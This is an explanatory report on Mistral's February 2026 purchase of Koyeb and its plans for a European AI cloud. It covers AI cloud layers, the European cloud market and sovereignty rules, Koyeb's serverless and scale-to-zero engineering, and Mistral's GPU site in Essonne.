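# Mistral's purchase of Koyeb and its attempt to build a European AI cloud

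## Background: AI clouds, Mistral and Europe's reliance on US providers

In February 2026 the French AI company Mistral agreed to buy Koyeb, a small Paris firm whose software runs applications without customers having to manage servers. According to Koyeb (2026), Mistral was buying the platform and team to speed up Mistral Compute, the cloud service it had announced eight months earlier.

Mistral had become known for its AI models. A cloud is a different business, in which the provider rents out computers that stay in a data centre, along with the software people need to use them. Most of the work is in layers of technology well below the model, and several kinds of company share it.

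### The layers of an AI cloud

An AI cloud's bottom layer is a site with a supply of electricity. The industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), because the power available limits how many chips a building can run. Utilities sell the electricity, and the cloud company often rents the building from a landlord. CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out computers for AI, had 43 data centres with over 850 MW of active power at the end of 2025, and contracts for about 3.1 GW in all, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It leases its buildings and has only begun to develop its own, so in a power cut it may have to wait for the landlord as well as the utility.

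The building houses GPUs (graphics processing units), the kind of chip developers use to train and run AI models. Training a large model can occupy thousands of them at once, and a GPU does no useful work while it waits for data from another GPU, so the network between them matters a great deal. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them. All of CoreWeave's GPUs come from Nvidia because its customers' contracts specify them. Much of its networking equipment also comes from Nvidia. CoreWeave has no long-term contract that guarantees supply, so it buys order by order, and the suppliers set the lead times.

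An AI cloud needs scheduling software on top of its hardware to assign jobs to machines, keep customers out of one another's data and spot a failing server before it spoils a long training run. Two common programs are Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing and queues large jobs, and Kubernetes, which keeps many smaller programs running across a fleet of servers. Both are free to use, and cloud companies usually build their own control systems around them. CoreWeave sells a combination of the two. Customers can also rent bare metal, meaning physical servers without the provider's virtual machines. This avoids the slowdown virtual machines cause but leaves more of the work to the customer.

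The next layer is a service that runs trained models to produce answers, which is called inference. A training job uses a fixed block of machines until it finishes, but inference requests arrive unevenly, and idle GPUs still cost their owner money. A service at this layer loads the model, answers requests, and adds or removes machines as demand changes. Large clouds, model developers and small specialists all sell such services. Koyeb was one of the specialists and ran its platform on bare-metal servers in ten locations.

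Applications sit on top: a chatbot, a coding assistant, a bank's document search. Here almost any software company can be the seller.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, divides the same stack differently, into five layers: energy, chips and computing infrastructure, cloud data centres, models, and applications. NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’* describes this "five-layer cake", which he presented at Davos in January 2026. This version gives models their own layer, but not the software between the data centre and the model, which was Koyeb's whole product.

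### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and full-stack providers

Hyperscalers are the very large general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out storage, databases and ordinary servers as well as GPUs. Amazon is the biggest, with 28% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, against 20% for Microsoft and 15% for Google, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026).

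A neocloud is a newer company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI work, and CoreWeave is the leading one. Neoclouds took in more than $25 billion in 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) forecasts that they will grow by 58% a year until 2031, which would be hard for any industry to sustain. Neoclouds and hyperscalers are not clearly separate, since several hyperscalers compete with CoreWeave and also buy capacity from it.

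A neocloud has to pay for its GPUs long before it earns back their price. CoreWeave handles this by borrowing against take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not they use it. These contracts run for about five years on average. At the end of 2025 the company had $60.7 billion of contracted revenue still to come, but it lost $1.2 billion that year on revenue of $5.1 billion.

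A full-stack provider sells every layer from computing hardware to models and applications. Google is the clearest example. It rents out chips of its own design, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that use them. It also runs a general cloud, which makes it a hyperscaler too. Mistral started with models and set out to become a full-stack provider by adding the layers below them.

### Mistral before June 2025

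Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company became known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces. In *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, a profile for the investment-research firm Sacra, Asplund credits Mistral 7B as the first open-weight model to come close to a leading proprietary one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a fraction of the running cost. By mid-2024 Mistral's models had passed 100 million downloads, and its chatbot, Le Chat, had a million users.

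Downloads bring in no money by themselves, and Mistral's lead in open models did not last. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released open models that were cheaper and more capable. According to Asplund, Mistral then turned to selling large companies private installations of its models, along with tools and engineering help. The customers he lists include the bank BNP Paribas, the carmaker Stellantis and the shipping group CMA CGM. He estimates that Mistral's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was only about $20 million in January 2025. Even if this outside estimate is off by half, Mistral was very small compared with companies that build data centres.

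Many of these customers ran the models on-premises, on machines they controlled. This suited banks and manufacturers that did not want their data to leave their premises. It also kept Mistral out of the hardware business, since the customers supplied the GPUs. Other customers could get the same models through the big global clouds, so they could choose a French model and still run it on an American company's servers. In *Mistral Compute* (2025), the announcement of its own service, Mistral promised to keep both options open.

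Mistral said the new service grew out of its own difficulties in training models, when GPUs were expensive and scarce and the tools were patchy. It said companies in its position had faced "a choice between a few third party cloud providers", but did not name the firms whose machines it had used for training. Before the new service, Mistral had models and a few applications but no computing service of its own to sell.

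### Who holds Europe's cloud market

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers hold about 15%, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). SAP and Deutsche Telekom lead the European providers with 2% each, and smaller American and Asian companies hold the rest of the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave matching figures in June 2026 when it proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a law to strengthen the sector.

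European cloud providers more than tripled their revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, and their share fell from 29% to 15%. That share has hardly moved since 2022, and John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, thinks it will stay there. US providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which he calls "an impossible hill to climb" for a challenger. He expects European firms to keep serving local customers with particular local needs.

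The Commission has a more ambitious goal of raising European providers' share of the cloud market to 30% by 2035. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports this goal alongside the scenarios in the Commission's own impact assessment, which range from 10% to 17%, with a baseline of 15%. If those scenarios exclude the effects of the new law, as the word "baseline" suggests, the law would have to account for nearly all of the increase.

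The 15% covers all cloud infrastructure, including plain storage. AI services are a fast-growing part of that market, and a provider could do much better or worse in them than the overall figure implies.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

European politicians and cloud salespeople promise "sovereignty", which can mean at least four things: where the data is stored, which countries' laws apply to it, who operates the service, and who supplies the chips. A service can do well on one of these and badly on another.

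Location is the easiest to provide, because an American company can build in Europe. Researchers at Oxford University counted 132 cloud sites with AI chips around the world. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 27 of them were in the EU, one more than in the United States. But US companies ran 87 of the 132 sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The Oxford team looked at only nine providers, three each from the US, China and Europe, so the count leaves out many small European clouds. Even so, the gap between 27 and six is wide enough to show that a site's location in Europe is a poor guide to who controls it.

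The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires any provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data in response to valid US legal process, wherever it stores that data, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*. To obtain the contents of communications, the authorities need a warrant from a US court, based on probable cause that the communications contain evidence of a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

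A data centre in Frankfurt therefore does not legally protect data that an American company controls. European providers are not automatically safe either, because the test is whether a company falls under US jurisdiction, and a European firm with enough business in the United States may do so. Customers can reduce their exposure by encrypting their data and keeping the only keys. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model ordinarily has to process unencrypted text to answer questions about it.

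The CLOUD Act concerns access to data. Losing the service altogether is a separate risk that depends more on who operates the machines. The European Commission's 2026 proposal lists it separately, as the risk that a decision taken outside Europe disrupts a service inside it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats operation as central and defines sovereignty in practice as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate those decisions and act within local limits. On this view, rules about data or software alone are inadequate because they assume that computing capacity is unlimited and interchangeable, when power, cooling and network connections prevent it from being either.

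The supply of chips is the hardest dependence to remove. A European company that owns its data centres, employs its own engineers and answers only to European courts will probably still buy GPUs designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan. US export controls can restrict that trade, and CoreWeave warns its investors that wider controls could limit the supply of components. James Landay, who helped survey "sovereign AI" products, says in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that few were fully domestic and that most of the smaller non-American sellers relied on Nvidia chips, US cloud partners or foreign models. He concludes that governments should choose which dependencies to accept rather than aim for complete independence.

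The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), written for its own purchasing, scores cloud providers on eight sovereignty objectives. For each one, officials divide the points a provider earns by the maximum and multiply the result by a weight. Supply chain has the largest weight, 20%. Operation counts for 15%, and legal exposure and control of data for 10% each, partly because the tender already contained other legal safeguards. Dependence on foreign processors also lowers a provider's score under technology, a separate objective worth 15%. A provider with no points for supply chain and full marks on everything else would still score 80%.

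For that reason the Commission also grades each objective from 0 to 4, in addition to calculating the total, and rejects any bidder that falls below the minimum grade on even one. Grade 4 requires "no critical non-EU dependencies", which is hard to reconcile with a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs. The Commission used this method in April 2026 to award a €180 million contract to four providers, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

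The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would extend a similar idea to public buyers across the EU, with four levels of assurance. According to Agence Europe, its impact assessment concludes that companies with a parent outside the EU could not qualify for levels 3 and 4. But it estimates that 70% of public-sector uses would need only level 1, which US hyperscalers can generally meet already. Another 20% would need only level 2, which remains open to foreign companies that can show they are free from interference by a third country. The estimate rests on conversations with three public authorities, so the true shares could be quite different. If it is roughly right, the law would reserve the remaining 10% or so of public-sector uses for European providers, which would have to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the rest.

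## 2020 to 2025: How Koyeb's serverless platform worked

### Founders and funding

Yann Léger, Édouard Bonlieu and Bastien Chatelard had all worked for the French cloud provider Scaleway before they started Koyeb in Paris. AIN.UA (2020) dates the founding to 2019, SiliconANGLE's *French serverless platform startup Koyeb raises $7M* (2023) to 2020, and Koyeb's announcement of the Mistral deal to 2021, when work began on the platform Mistral bought. Koyeb's earlier product processed data that customers kept with several storage providers.

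ISAI, a French investment fund, led a €1.4 million round in October 2020. The other investors included Xavier Niel, the majority owner of Scaleway's parent company, and Zachary Smith, who ran the bare-metal server business at the American company Equinix, according to Koyeb (2020). Another French fund, Serena, led a $7 million round three years later. The two rounds come to less than $9 million, far too little to build data centres. Koyeb rented its servers and concentrated on the software.

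### Why Koyeb left Kubernetes

In a serverless service, the provider starts, scales and stops the servers, and the customer supplies only the application. Koyeb (2021) considered four ways to build one. It could resell a large cloud's finished services, which would be quick but would impose all of that cloud's limits. It could also use Kubernetes, write its own system for rented servers, or buy and install its own hardware. The founders had installed and even built servers in earlier jobs, so they decided against doing so again and chose Kubernetes.

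Koyeb used Kubernetes for two years and found it a poor fit. A typical company uses Kubernetes to run its own programs, which need little protection from one another, but Koyeb ran code from unrelated customers side by side. It tried gVisor, which puts a barrier between an application and the operating system, but found it slow. Support for stronger barriers was still experimental. Each new location needed a complete Kubernetes cluster, and new versions came out so often that testing them was becoming a full-time job.

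Kubernetes also took up memory that Koyeb could have sold. According to Koyeb's figures for its own clusters, it used 10% to 25% of the memory on each server, compared with about 100 MB for the system Koyeb built to replace it. On a server with 256 GB, the new system would save roughly 26 to 64 GB. A better-tuned Kubernetes might do well enough for other companies, but Koyeb sold servers in small slices, so even half that saving would have mattered.

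Koyeb kept Kubernetes for the control plane, the programs that take customers' instructions and manage the platform. The control plane could not run on Koyeb's own platform, because a failure there would also have taken down the tools needed to repair it.

### From a customer's code to a running application

Suppose a customer wants three copies of a web application in Frankfurt, each with 4 GB of memory. The customer either connects a code repository or supplies a container, a package with the application and the other software it needs. If the customer connects a repository, Koyeb builds the container and stores it in a registry.

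The order then goes to the control plane, which saves it in a database. According to Koyeb's *Building a global deployment platform is hard, here is why*, a program then splits the order by region and sends each region its part, so a customer can have large machines in Frankfurt and small ones in Washington.

In each region, a scheduler called Nomad, from the American company HashiCorp, manages a cluster of servers. Koyeb preferred Nomad to Kubernetes because it does less. Nomad picks a server for each copy of the application, and a small Nomad program on that server fetches the container and starts it. If the server fails, Nomad restarts the application on another one.

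The container runs inside a small virtual machine, or microVM. Containers on one server normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in that kernel could let one customer reach another's data. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which isolates customers much better, but ordinary virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory. Koyeb used Firecracker, a program Amazon created to run very light virtual machines. This let Koyeb rent bare-metal servers and divide them safely among many customers.

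Once the application is running, a companion program to Nomad adjusts the number of copies. It regularly compares requests, processor use or memory use with a target the customer has set. A copy's processor use is the average across its processors. The program waits about a minute between changes and removes only one copy at a time, according to Koyeb's *The engineering behind autoscaling with HashiCorp's Nomad on a global serverless platform* (2024). Otherwise, a brief lull could shut down most of an application's copies just before its users came back.

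Koyeb split the platform into regions mainly because Nomad's central programs constantly exchange messages with every server, and those messages take longer to cross an ocean. Koyeb put each region's controls on the same continent as its servers, aiming for a delay of 40 milliseconds or less. Accounts, billing and the main database stayed in one global cluster.

The split also limits the damage from failures. If a data centre goes down, Nomad can move its applications to another in the same region. If a whole region goes down, only applications that customers have also placed elsewhere stay online. If the global cluster goes down, nobody can deploy anything new, but existing applications keep running. When Koyeb's staff accidentally deleted the global cluster of their test system, the test regions kept running. The design also made expansion quicker. Frankfurt took months, Washington took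 less than one month, and the next four regions took half as long as Washington.

### How requests reach the application

In Koyeb's original design, described in its *Building a Multi-Region Service Mesh with Kuma/Envoy, Anycast BGP, and mTLS* (2021), a visitor's request went first to one of 55 edge locations around the world. These locations shared the same internet addresses, so normal internet routing sent each visitor to a nearby one. If the edge server had a valid stored response, it returned it immediately. Otherwise, it forwarded the request to the nearest region with the application, where a gateway chose one of the application's running copies.

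A small proxy beside each copy decrypted incoming traffic and blocked callers that lacked permission. The proxies ran Envoy, a free program that directs network traffic, and got their settings from Kuma, another free program.

As Koyeb grew, Kuma took longer and longer to work out and deliver the settings, and a new application could take up to five minutes to go live. In September 2024 Koyeb removed Kuma and the individual proxies, so the platform Mistral bought did not contain them. Koyeb's *70% Faster Deployments and High-Performance Private Network* (2024) describes the replacement, in which the kernel of each server handles and encrypts private traffic between applications. Koyeb kept Envoy as the load balancer, which spreads visitors' requests among each application's copies. New applications then took between a couple of seconds and 90 seconds to go live.

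By July 2025, deployment usually took under 30 seconds, not counting the time to build the container. Koyeb's *From Envoy to Consul* (2025), published that month, describes a fault that had pushed this up to several minutes and traces it entirely to one setting. The load balancers get their list of running applications from Consul, another HashiCorp program. An engineer had switched on a setting that stores local copies of Consul's answers, to protect the platform if Consul went down. But the list changed so often that constantly refreshing the copies overloaded Consul. Most of the programs in Koyeb's platform are free for anyone to use, so a buyer would be paying in good part for a team that has already found faults like this one.

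### Multicloud, and whose servers Koyeb used

"Multicloud" usually means that a company buys from several cloud providers, often a different one for each job. Koyeb also applied the idea to its own platform, which it designed to run on many providers' servers so that it could choose a provider by location and meet customers' sovereignty requirements. A customer that needs its data to stay in France, for example, can pick a site there, and Koyeb can rent it from a different company than it uses in Tokyo. Koyeb also offers large customers installations on their own premises, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

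In 2024, Koyeb began offering its service on Amazon's servers in Virginia. Some customers kept their databases with Amazon and faced high charges for moving data out of its cloud. The mobile game company Sush was one of them, and its technology chief said in Koyeb's *AWS Regions Public Preview* (2024) that switching to Koyeb's Amazon region had halved its costs. Customers could move an application between Amazon and Koyeb's other sites by changing one setting, but this did not move the database, which had tied Sush to Amazon.

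Koyeb said in 2026 that it had ten locations. Its documentation names six main regions (Frankfurt, Paris, Washington, Singapore, Tokyo and the Amazon site in Virginia) and lists others as previews. Koyeb's *Data Processing Agreement* (2021) names Equinix, IBM, Amazon and Scaleway as the companies whose infrastructure ran customers' applications, and only Scaleway is European. The control plane ran on Google's cloud in Belgium. Another American company, Vultr, was supporting the San Francisco region by March 2025, according to Vultr (2025).

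The agreement does not show which suppliers serve which sites, and it is probably out of date, although Koyeb was still publishing it after the Mistral deal. Koyeb's FAQ includes a sample of the IP addresses its Frankfurt servers use. Nearly all of them belong to Hetzner, a German company, or OVHcloud, a French one, neither of which appears in the agreement. Koyeb's Frankfurt customers may therefore well have been on European companies' machines.

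Even there, the service depended on an American supplier, Google, for its control plane. If Google had cut it off, running applications should have kept working, as the test regions did, but customers could not have deployed or changed anything until Koyeb rebuilt the control plane elsewhere. Koyeb says its infrastructure suppliers had no access to the data on the machines. Its multicloud design made each American supplier easier to replace.

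### Making room for GPUs

Firecracker is small partly because it omits some features, including a way to give a virtual machine direct control of a physical device in the server. An AI application needs that control to use a GPU. Koyeb opened its first GPU service to selected customers in April 2024 and wanted one system for every kind of chip, so it replaced Firecracker with Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program that supports more hardware.

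The change was harder because the rest of the platform had been built around Firecracker, so Koyeb added a layer called Kata Containers, which makes a virtual machine look like an ordinary container to the software above it. Nomad sends the command to start a container, and Kata uses Cloud Hypervisor to start a virtual machine with the container inside. According to Koyeb's *Scale-to-Zero* (2025), the company can now replace Cloud Hypervisor without rebuilding everything else.

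Koyeb also used the platform to rent out AI chips from Tenstorrent, a much smaller competitor of Nvidia. This was only a modest step away from dependence on Nvidia, because most AI software is still written for Nvidia hardware.

### Scale-to-zero and Light Sleep

At the end of 2025 Koyeb charged $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, for an Nvidia H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. Scale-to-zero switches an idle application off and starts it again when a request arrives, so a company that needs the GPU for only two hours a day can pay $5 instead of $60.

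Koyeb introduced scale-to-zero in December 2024 for both GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs). After five minutes without a request, the platform stopped the application and stopped charging for it. Koyeb called this kind of shutdown Deep Sleep. The next request started a new virtual machine, which took one to five seconds, a delay known as a cold start. In *Scale to Zero* (2024), Koyeb promised to cut the delay to a few hundred milliseconds within "a couple of weeks", but doing so took eight months.

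The faster version, Light Sleep, saves a snapshot of the virtual machine, including its memory. Restoring a snapshot is much quicker than starting from nothing because the application resumes where it stopped. Cloud Hypervisor could already save and restore virtual machines, but Koyeb ran into two problems when it tried this. The restored machine could not reconnect to files it shared with the server, so Koyeb stopped sharing files that way. It also had no network connection, so Koyeb had to modify Kata to reconnect it to the network.

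The remaining problem was to decide when an application should sleep and wake without confusing the rest of the platform. The process runs in five steps:

1. **Counting traffic.** Koyeb uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that lets engineers run small, restricted programs inside the kernel. One such program on each server counts the packets of data that arrive for each application. A helper program reads the counts and starts the shutdown when no new packets have come for a set time.

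2. **Ignoring health checks.** Consul regularly sends each application a test request to see whether it is still working. If those requests counted as traffic, nothing would ever be idle. The server therefore marks Consul's packets, and the eBPF program leaves marked packets out of the count.

3. **Saving the machine.** The helper program pauses the virtual machine and writes its whole state to disk. It also records that the application is asleep, in a table it shares with the eBPF program.

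4. **Answering for the sleeping application.** A paused application cannot respond to health checks, and Nomad would normally treat it as broken and restart it. The eBPF program redirects the checks to a dummy web server, which always replies that all is well.

5. **Waking up.** When a real packet arrives, the eBPF program alerts the helper program, which restores the virtual machine from disk. The application misses that first packet. But TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, sends a packet again if it gets no reply, and by then the application is running.

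The fifth step meant Koyeb didn't have to build a system to hold requests during the restart. But TCP normally waits about a second before first retrying a new connection, so some users will wait longer than the restart takes unless Koyeb's load balancers retry sooner.

The restart takes about 200 milliseconds, a delay few people would notice, according to Koyeb's *Avoid Cold Starts With Scale-to-Zero Light Sleep* (2025). Koyeb's later posts give 250 milliseconds as the best case. Only applications open to the internet can use scale-to-zero, and requests in HTTP/2, a common newer version of the web's protocol, cannot wake a sleeping application, according to Koyeb's *Scale-to-Zero*.

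### Why GPUs are harder

Light Sleep works only on CPUs, although idle GPUs waste far more money. A running AI model sits in the GPU's own memory, which a snapshot of the virtual machine does not capture. To put a GPU application into Light Sleep, Koyeb would also have to copy that memory and later restore it exactly. In August 2025, Koyeb said that not all hardware supported this.

Size is another difficulty. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, while many small web applications need less than 1 GB. Reading 80 GB back at 5 GB a second, a reasonable speed for a fast disk, would take 16 seconds. Waking a GPU with full memory in about 200 milliseconds would therefore require much faster storage, even if the hardware otherwise allowed it.

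GPU applications can still use Deep Sleep, but the one to five seconds covers only creating the virtual machine. A large model then has to load before it can respond. Koyeb suggests in its documentation that some machine-learning applications be kept awake for longer because they start slowly.

In the following months, GPU services began starting twice as fast as before, according to Koyeb's *Serverless AI Infrastructure Going into 2026*, but its list of the year's new features does not include GPU snapshots. In August 2026 the documentation still offered Light Sleep for CPUs only. Mistral was buying a platform that could run models on GPUs and switch them off when idle, but could not yet use its quickest restart method on GPUs.

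### What sleeping saves

Koyeb planned to charge 15% of the normal price for a CPU application in Light Sleep. An application that was busy for two hours a day and asleep for the other 22 would cost as much as 5.3 hours at the normal price (2 + 22 × 0.15), 78% less than running it all day.

| | Always on | Light Sleep | Deep Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart time | None | About 200 milliseconds | 1 to 5 seconds, plus any loading |
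| Works with GPUs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Price while idle | 100% | 15% planned, free in preview | Free |
| Cost of 2 busy and 22 idle hours | 24 hours' worth | 5.3 hours' worth | 2 hours' worth |

Real bills would differ slightly. An application stays awake at full price for at least five minutes after its last request, so two separate busy hours would bring the total to about 5.4 hours' worth. The example fits an application with one busy hour in the morning and another in the evening, because Koyeb moves an application from Light Sleep to Deep Sleep after 12 idle hours at most. If the two busy hours were back to back, the application would spend about 12 hours in Light Sleep and 10 in Deep Sleep, which is free. The total would fall to about 3.8 hours' worth, but the next day's first visitor would wait longer.

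These savings were still partly hypothetical in August 2026. Light Sleep was still a free preview, and Koyeb said in its documentation only that it would charge for the feature later, without repeating the 15% figure. The savings also shrink quickly for busier applications. An application that receives a request every four minutes, day and night, never sleeps and so saves nothing.

### Sandboxes for AI-written code

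In November 2025 Koyeb released a preview of Koyeb Sandboxes, isolated environments in which customers can run code they do not trust. Much of the demand came from AI agents. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Any of these programs might delete files or use up memory if it runs on a company's own servers, and nobody can check thousands of them a day by hand. One Koyeb customer, app.build, was already creating tens of thousands of containers a day for this kind of work.

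A developer or the agent creates a sandbox with a short command that names the container to start from. Further commands copy files in, run programs, read their output and delete the sandbox. Each sandbox runs in its own virtual machine, so a program that crashes or damages the system inside does not affect other customers. Sandboxes can use CPUs or GPUs, and can run for seconds or stay open for long jobs.

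Little of the underlying technology was new. Koyeb had noticed that many customers were writing similar tools to run commands and manage files on its platform, and it turned those tools into a product. Sandbox prices started at $0.000001 a second and rose with machine size. At the lowest price, running 10,000 sandboxes for five minutes each would cost $3.

The isolation protects other systems from the code in the sandbox, but not whatever the customer puts inside. If an agent's sandbox contains a password and has an internet connection, a malicious program running there can send the password out. Customers have to decide which files and passwords each agent needs.

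## June 2025 to early February 2026: Mistral announces and starts its own cloud

While Koyeb was working on Light Sleep, Mistral was preparing to run its own cloud. It announced Mistral Compute on June 11, 2025, at an Nvidia conference held as part of the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. Nvidia would supply 18,000 GPUs for the first phase, and Huang presented the plan on stage. On the same day, NVIDIA (2025) promised GPUs for two smaller deployments elsewhere in Europe, with 14,000 going to British data centres run by the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale and 10,000 to an industrial AI cloud in Germany.

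### What Mistral planned to sell

Mistral planned to offer services ranging from bare-metal servers to a fully managed platform. Customers with their own engineers could rent the machines and install everything themselves, while those without could hand over an application and leave the rest to Mistral, an arrangement known as platform as a service. Between these options, Mistral planned to sell scheduling software and APIs, the interfaces through which a customer's programs send requests to a model.

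According to NVIDIA, customers could build and run applications with Mistral's models or other developers' open models. That widened the market but made the work harder, since Mistral would have to run software it had not written.

The offer included Mistral's training suite, for customers who wanted models specialised in one region or field. Mistral gave defence technology, drug discovery and financial markets as examples. This set the service apart from ordinary neoclouds, which usually have not trained a leading model.

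Mistral wanted governments, companies and research laboratories as customers, both in Europe and elsewhere. It said the Middle East, Asia and the whole Southern Hemisphere needed "an alternative to US or China-based cloud and AI providers". It was also willing to sell to American and Chinese companies that wanted to serve European customers from machines in Europe.

Ten organisations signed up as launch partners. Eight were French: the bank BNP Paribas, the telecoms company Orange, the railway SNCF, the defence company Thales, the utility Veolia, the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, the software company Mirakl and the research laboratory Kyutai. The other two were Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and SLB, an oilfield services company. Orange was also a competitor, because it was building its own AI service on Nvidia hardware.

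ActuIA, a French AI news site, counted the ten among the project's first clients and partners. Mistral only thanked them for their support and did not say what any of them had agreed to buy. None can have been using the service as a customer in 2025, because Mistral took on its first outside customers in March 2026.

### Why Mistral wanted its own machines

Mistral gave a political reason as well as the practical one about scarce GPUs and patchy tools. It said that ownership of AI infrastructure should not be restricted to two or three powerful companies. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, told the news agency AFP that hardware in Europe would give firms the "strategic autonomy they need". President Emmanuel Macron's office said that Europe hosted less than 5% of the world's computing power but used 20%, according to AFP's *Nvidia trumpets European AI infrastructure push* (2025). If those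 figures are right, at least three-quarters of the computing that Europeans use happens outside Europe.

Mistral was one of those users. It had run on Microsoft's and Google's clouds and was a known customer of CoreWeave and of Scaleway, the French provider where Koyeb's founders used to work, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). It had also used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

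A simpler argument for the cloud is commercial, although Mistral did not make it in the announcement. A company that trains large models needs thousands of GPUs at some times and far fewer at others. By owning GPUs instead of renting them, it avoids paying another company's margin and can sell the hours it doesn't need.

Nvidia had its own interest in the plan, since US export restrictions were limiting its sales to China and it was looking for growth in other markets. Huang told the Paris audience that Europe's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. Besides using Nvidia's chips, Mistral said it would follow Nvidia's reference architectures, which are standard designs for connecting GPUs, networks and storage. It also planned to offer capacity through an Nvidia marketplace called DGX Cloud Lepton. Relying on Nvidia's designs and marketplace let Mistral build the cloud faster,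 but it also made switching to another chipmaker later more difficult.

### The site in Essonne

In its announcement, Mistral promised "tens of thousands of GPUs" but did not say where they would be. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* reported that the first ones would be in Essonne, a département just south of Paris. ActuIA gave the data centre's capacity as 40 MW, with a possible expansion to 100 MW, and expected the service to open in 2026.

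In February 2025, before it announced its cloud, Mistral disclosed that it would use the site, a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, in Essonne, built by the French company Eclairion, according to Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*. Eclairion assembles data centres from modules, and its four-hectare site had room for up to 60 MW. The trade publication DCD reported at the time that Eclairion was hosting a training cluster for Mistral, a large group of connected GPUs for developing Mistral's own models.

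A third company, Fluidstack, then a London firm that assembled and managed GPUs for AI developers, was to deliver the cluster. It described a 40 MW site with more than 18,000 GPUs and room to grow beyond 100 MW, with the first batch of GPUs in operation by summer 2025. The partners called the cluster Europe's largest GPU supercomputer, according to insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025).

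Mistral approved the idea of a cloud only in April 2025, according to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. Two months later it announced Mistral Compute with the same site, the same 40 MW and the same 18,000 GPUs. Mistral therefore most likely decided to sell part of the capacity of a cluster it had planned for its own training. This lowered the risk, because Mistral could use any GPUs it failed to rent out, but it also meant that customers and Mistral's researchers would compete for the same machines.

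Eclairion owns the building, and Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel* lists Mistral as a tenant. Mistral pays for the equipment inside and the rent. Like CoreWeave, it depends on its landlord in a power cut. Several accounts nonetheless call the site Mistral's data centre or say that Mistral is building it. For example, *Overview of the French market and French legal framework*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, says that Mistral is building a €1 billion data centre in Essonne.

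Fluidstack's role became less certain. The company moved to the United States, and in March 2026 Laurent, citing Bloomberg, wrote that it had revised its French plans to focus on investing in the US. Mistral named no industrial partners for the Essonne site in its statement that month. If Fluidstack had dropped out by then, Mistral had to do more of the work itself.

### 18,000 of what?

On the day of the launch, Nvidia published two versions of its best-known figure, promising "18,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell systems" in its press release and 18,000 "Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs" on its blog. The two amounts could be very different, because "system" can mean anything from one chip to a cabinet full of them.

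Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia GPUs, and Blackwell Ultra is its improved version. Grace is an ordinary processor that works alongside them. Nvidia combines one Grace with two Blackwell GPUs in a unit called the GB200, or with two Blackwell Ultra GPUs in the GB300. It then packs 36 of these units, with 72 GPUs in all, into a rack about the size of a wardrobe. One GB300 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, according to RISE's *European 1MW rack is on the way in the H-DINI project* (2025); RISE is a Swedish research institute. With that figure it is easy to work out how much electricity each meaning of "system" would require:

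| Meaning of "system" | GPUs | Racks | Power for the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 18,000 | 250 | 30 MW |
| One Grace with two GPUs | 36,000 | 500 | 60 MW |
| One full rack | 1,296,000 | 18,000 | 2,160 MW |

The figure of 18,000 fits a 40 MW site only if it counts individual GPUs, which would leave about 10 MW for storage, networking and cooling. Even at 150 kilowatts per rack, the 250 racks would need only 37.5 MW. Fluidstack had also counted GPUs in its announcement.

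The loose wording was still in use in June 2026, when NVIDIA wrote that Mistral's first deployment was running "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems". Even if "systems" again means GPUs, that figure is hard to reconcile with the 13,800 GB300s for which Mistral had taken out a loan in March. Laurent reported that the GB300s would bring the site to 44 MW, but the two sets together would make 31,800 GPUs and need about 53 MW.

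The simplest explanation is that 18,000 was the total for both generations, as Nvidia's blog had said in 2025. Mistral would then have had about 4,200 GB200 GPUs and 13,800 GB300s, though this is only an estimate because Mistral has not published the split. The GB200s, which Mistral put to work first, would have filled fewer than 60 racks and drawn about 7 MW. That is a useful amount of computing for a company of Mistral's size, but a small fraction of what CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025.

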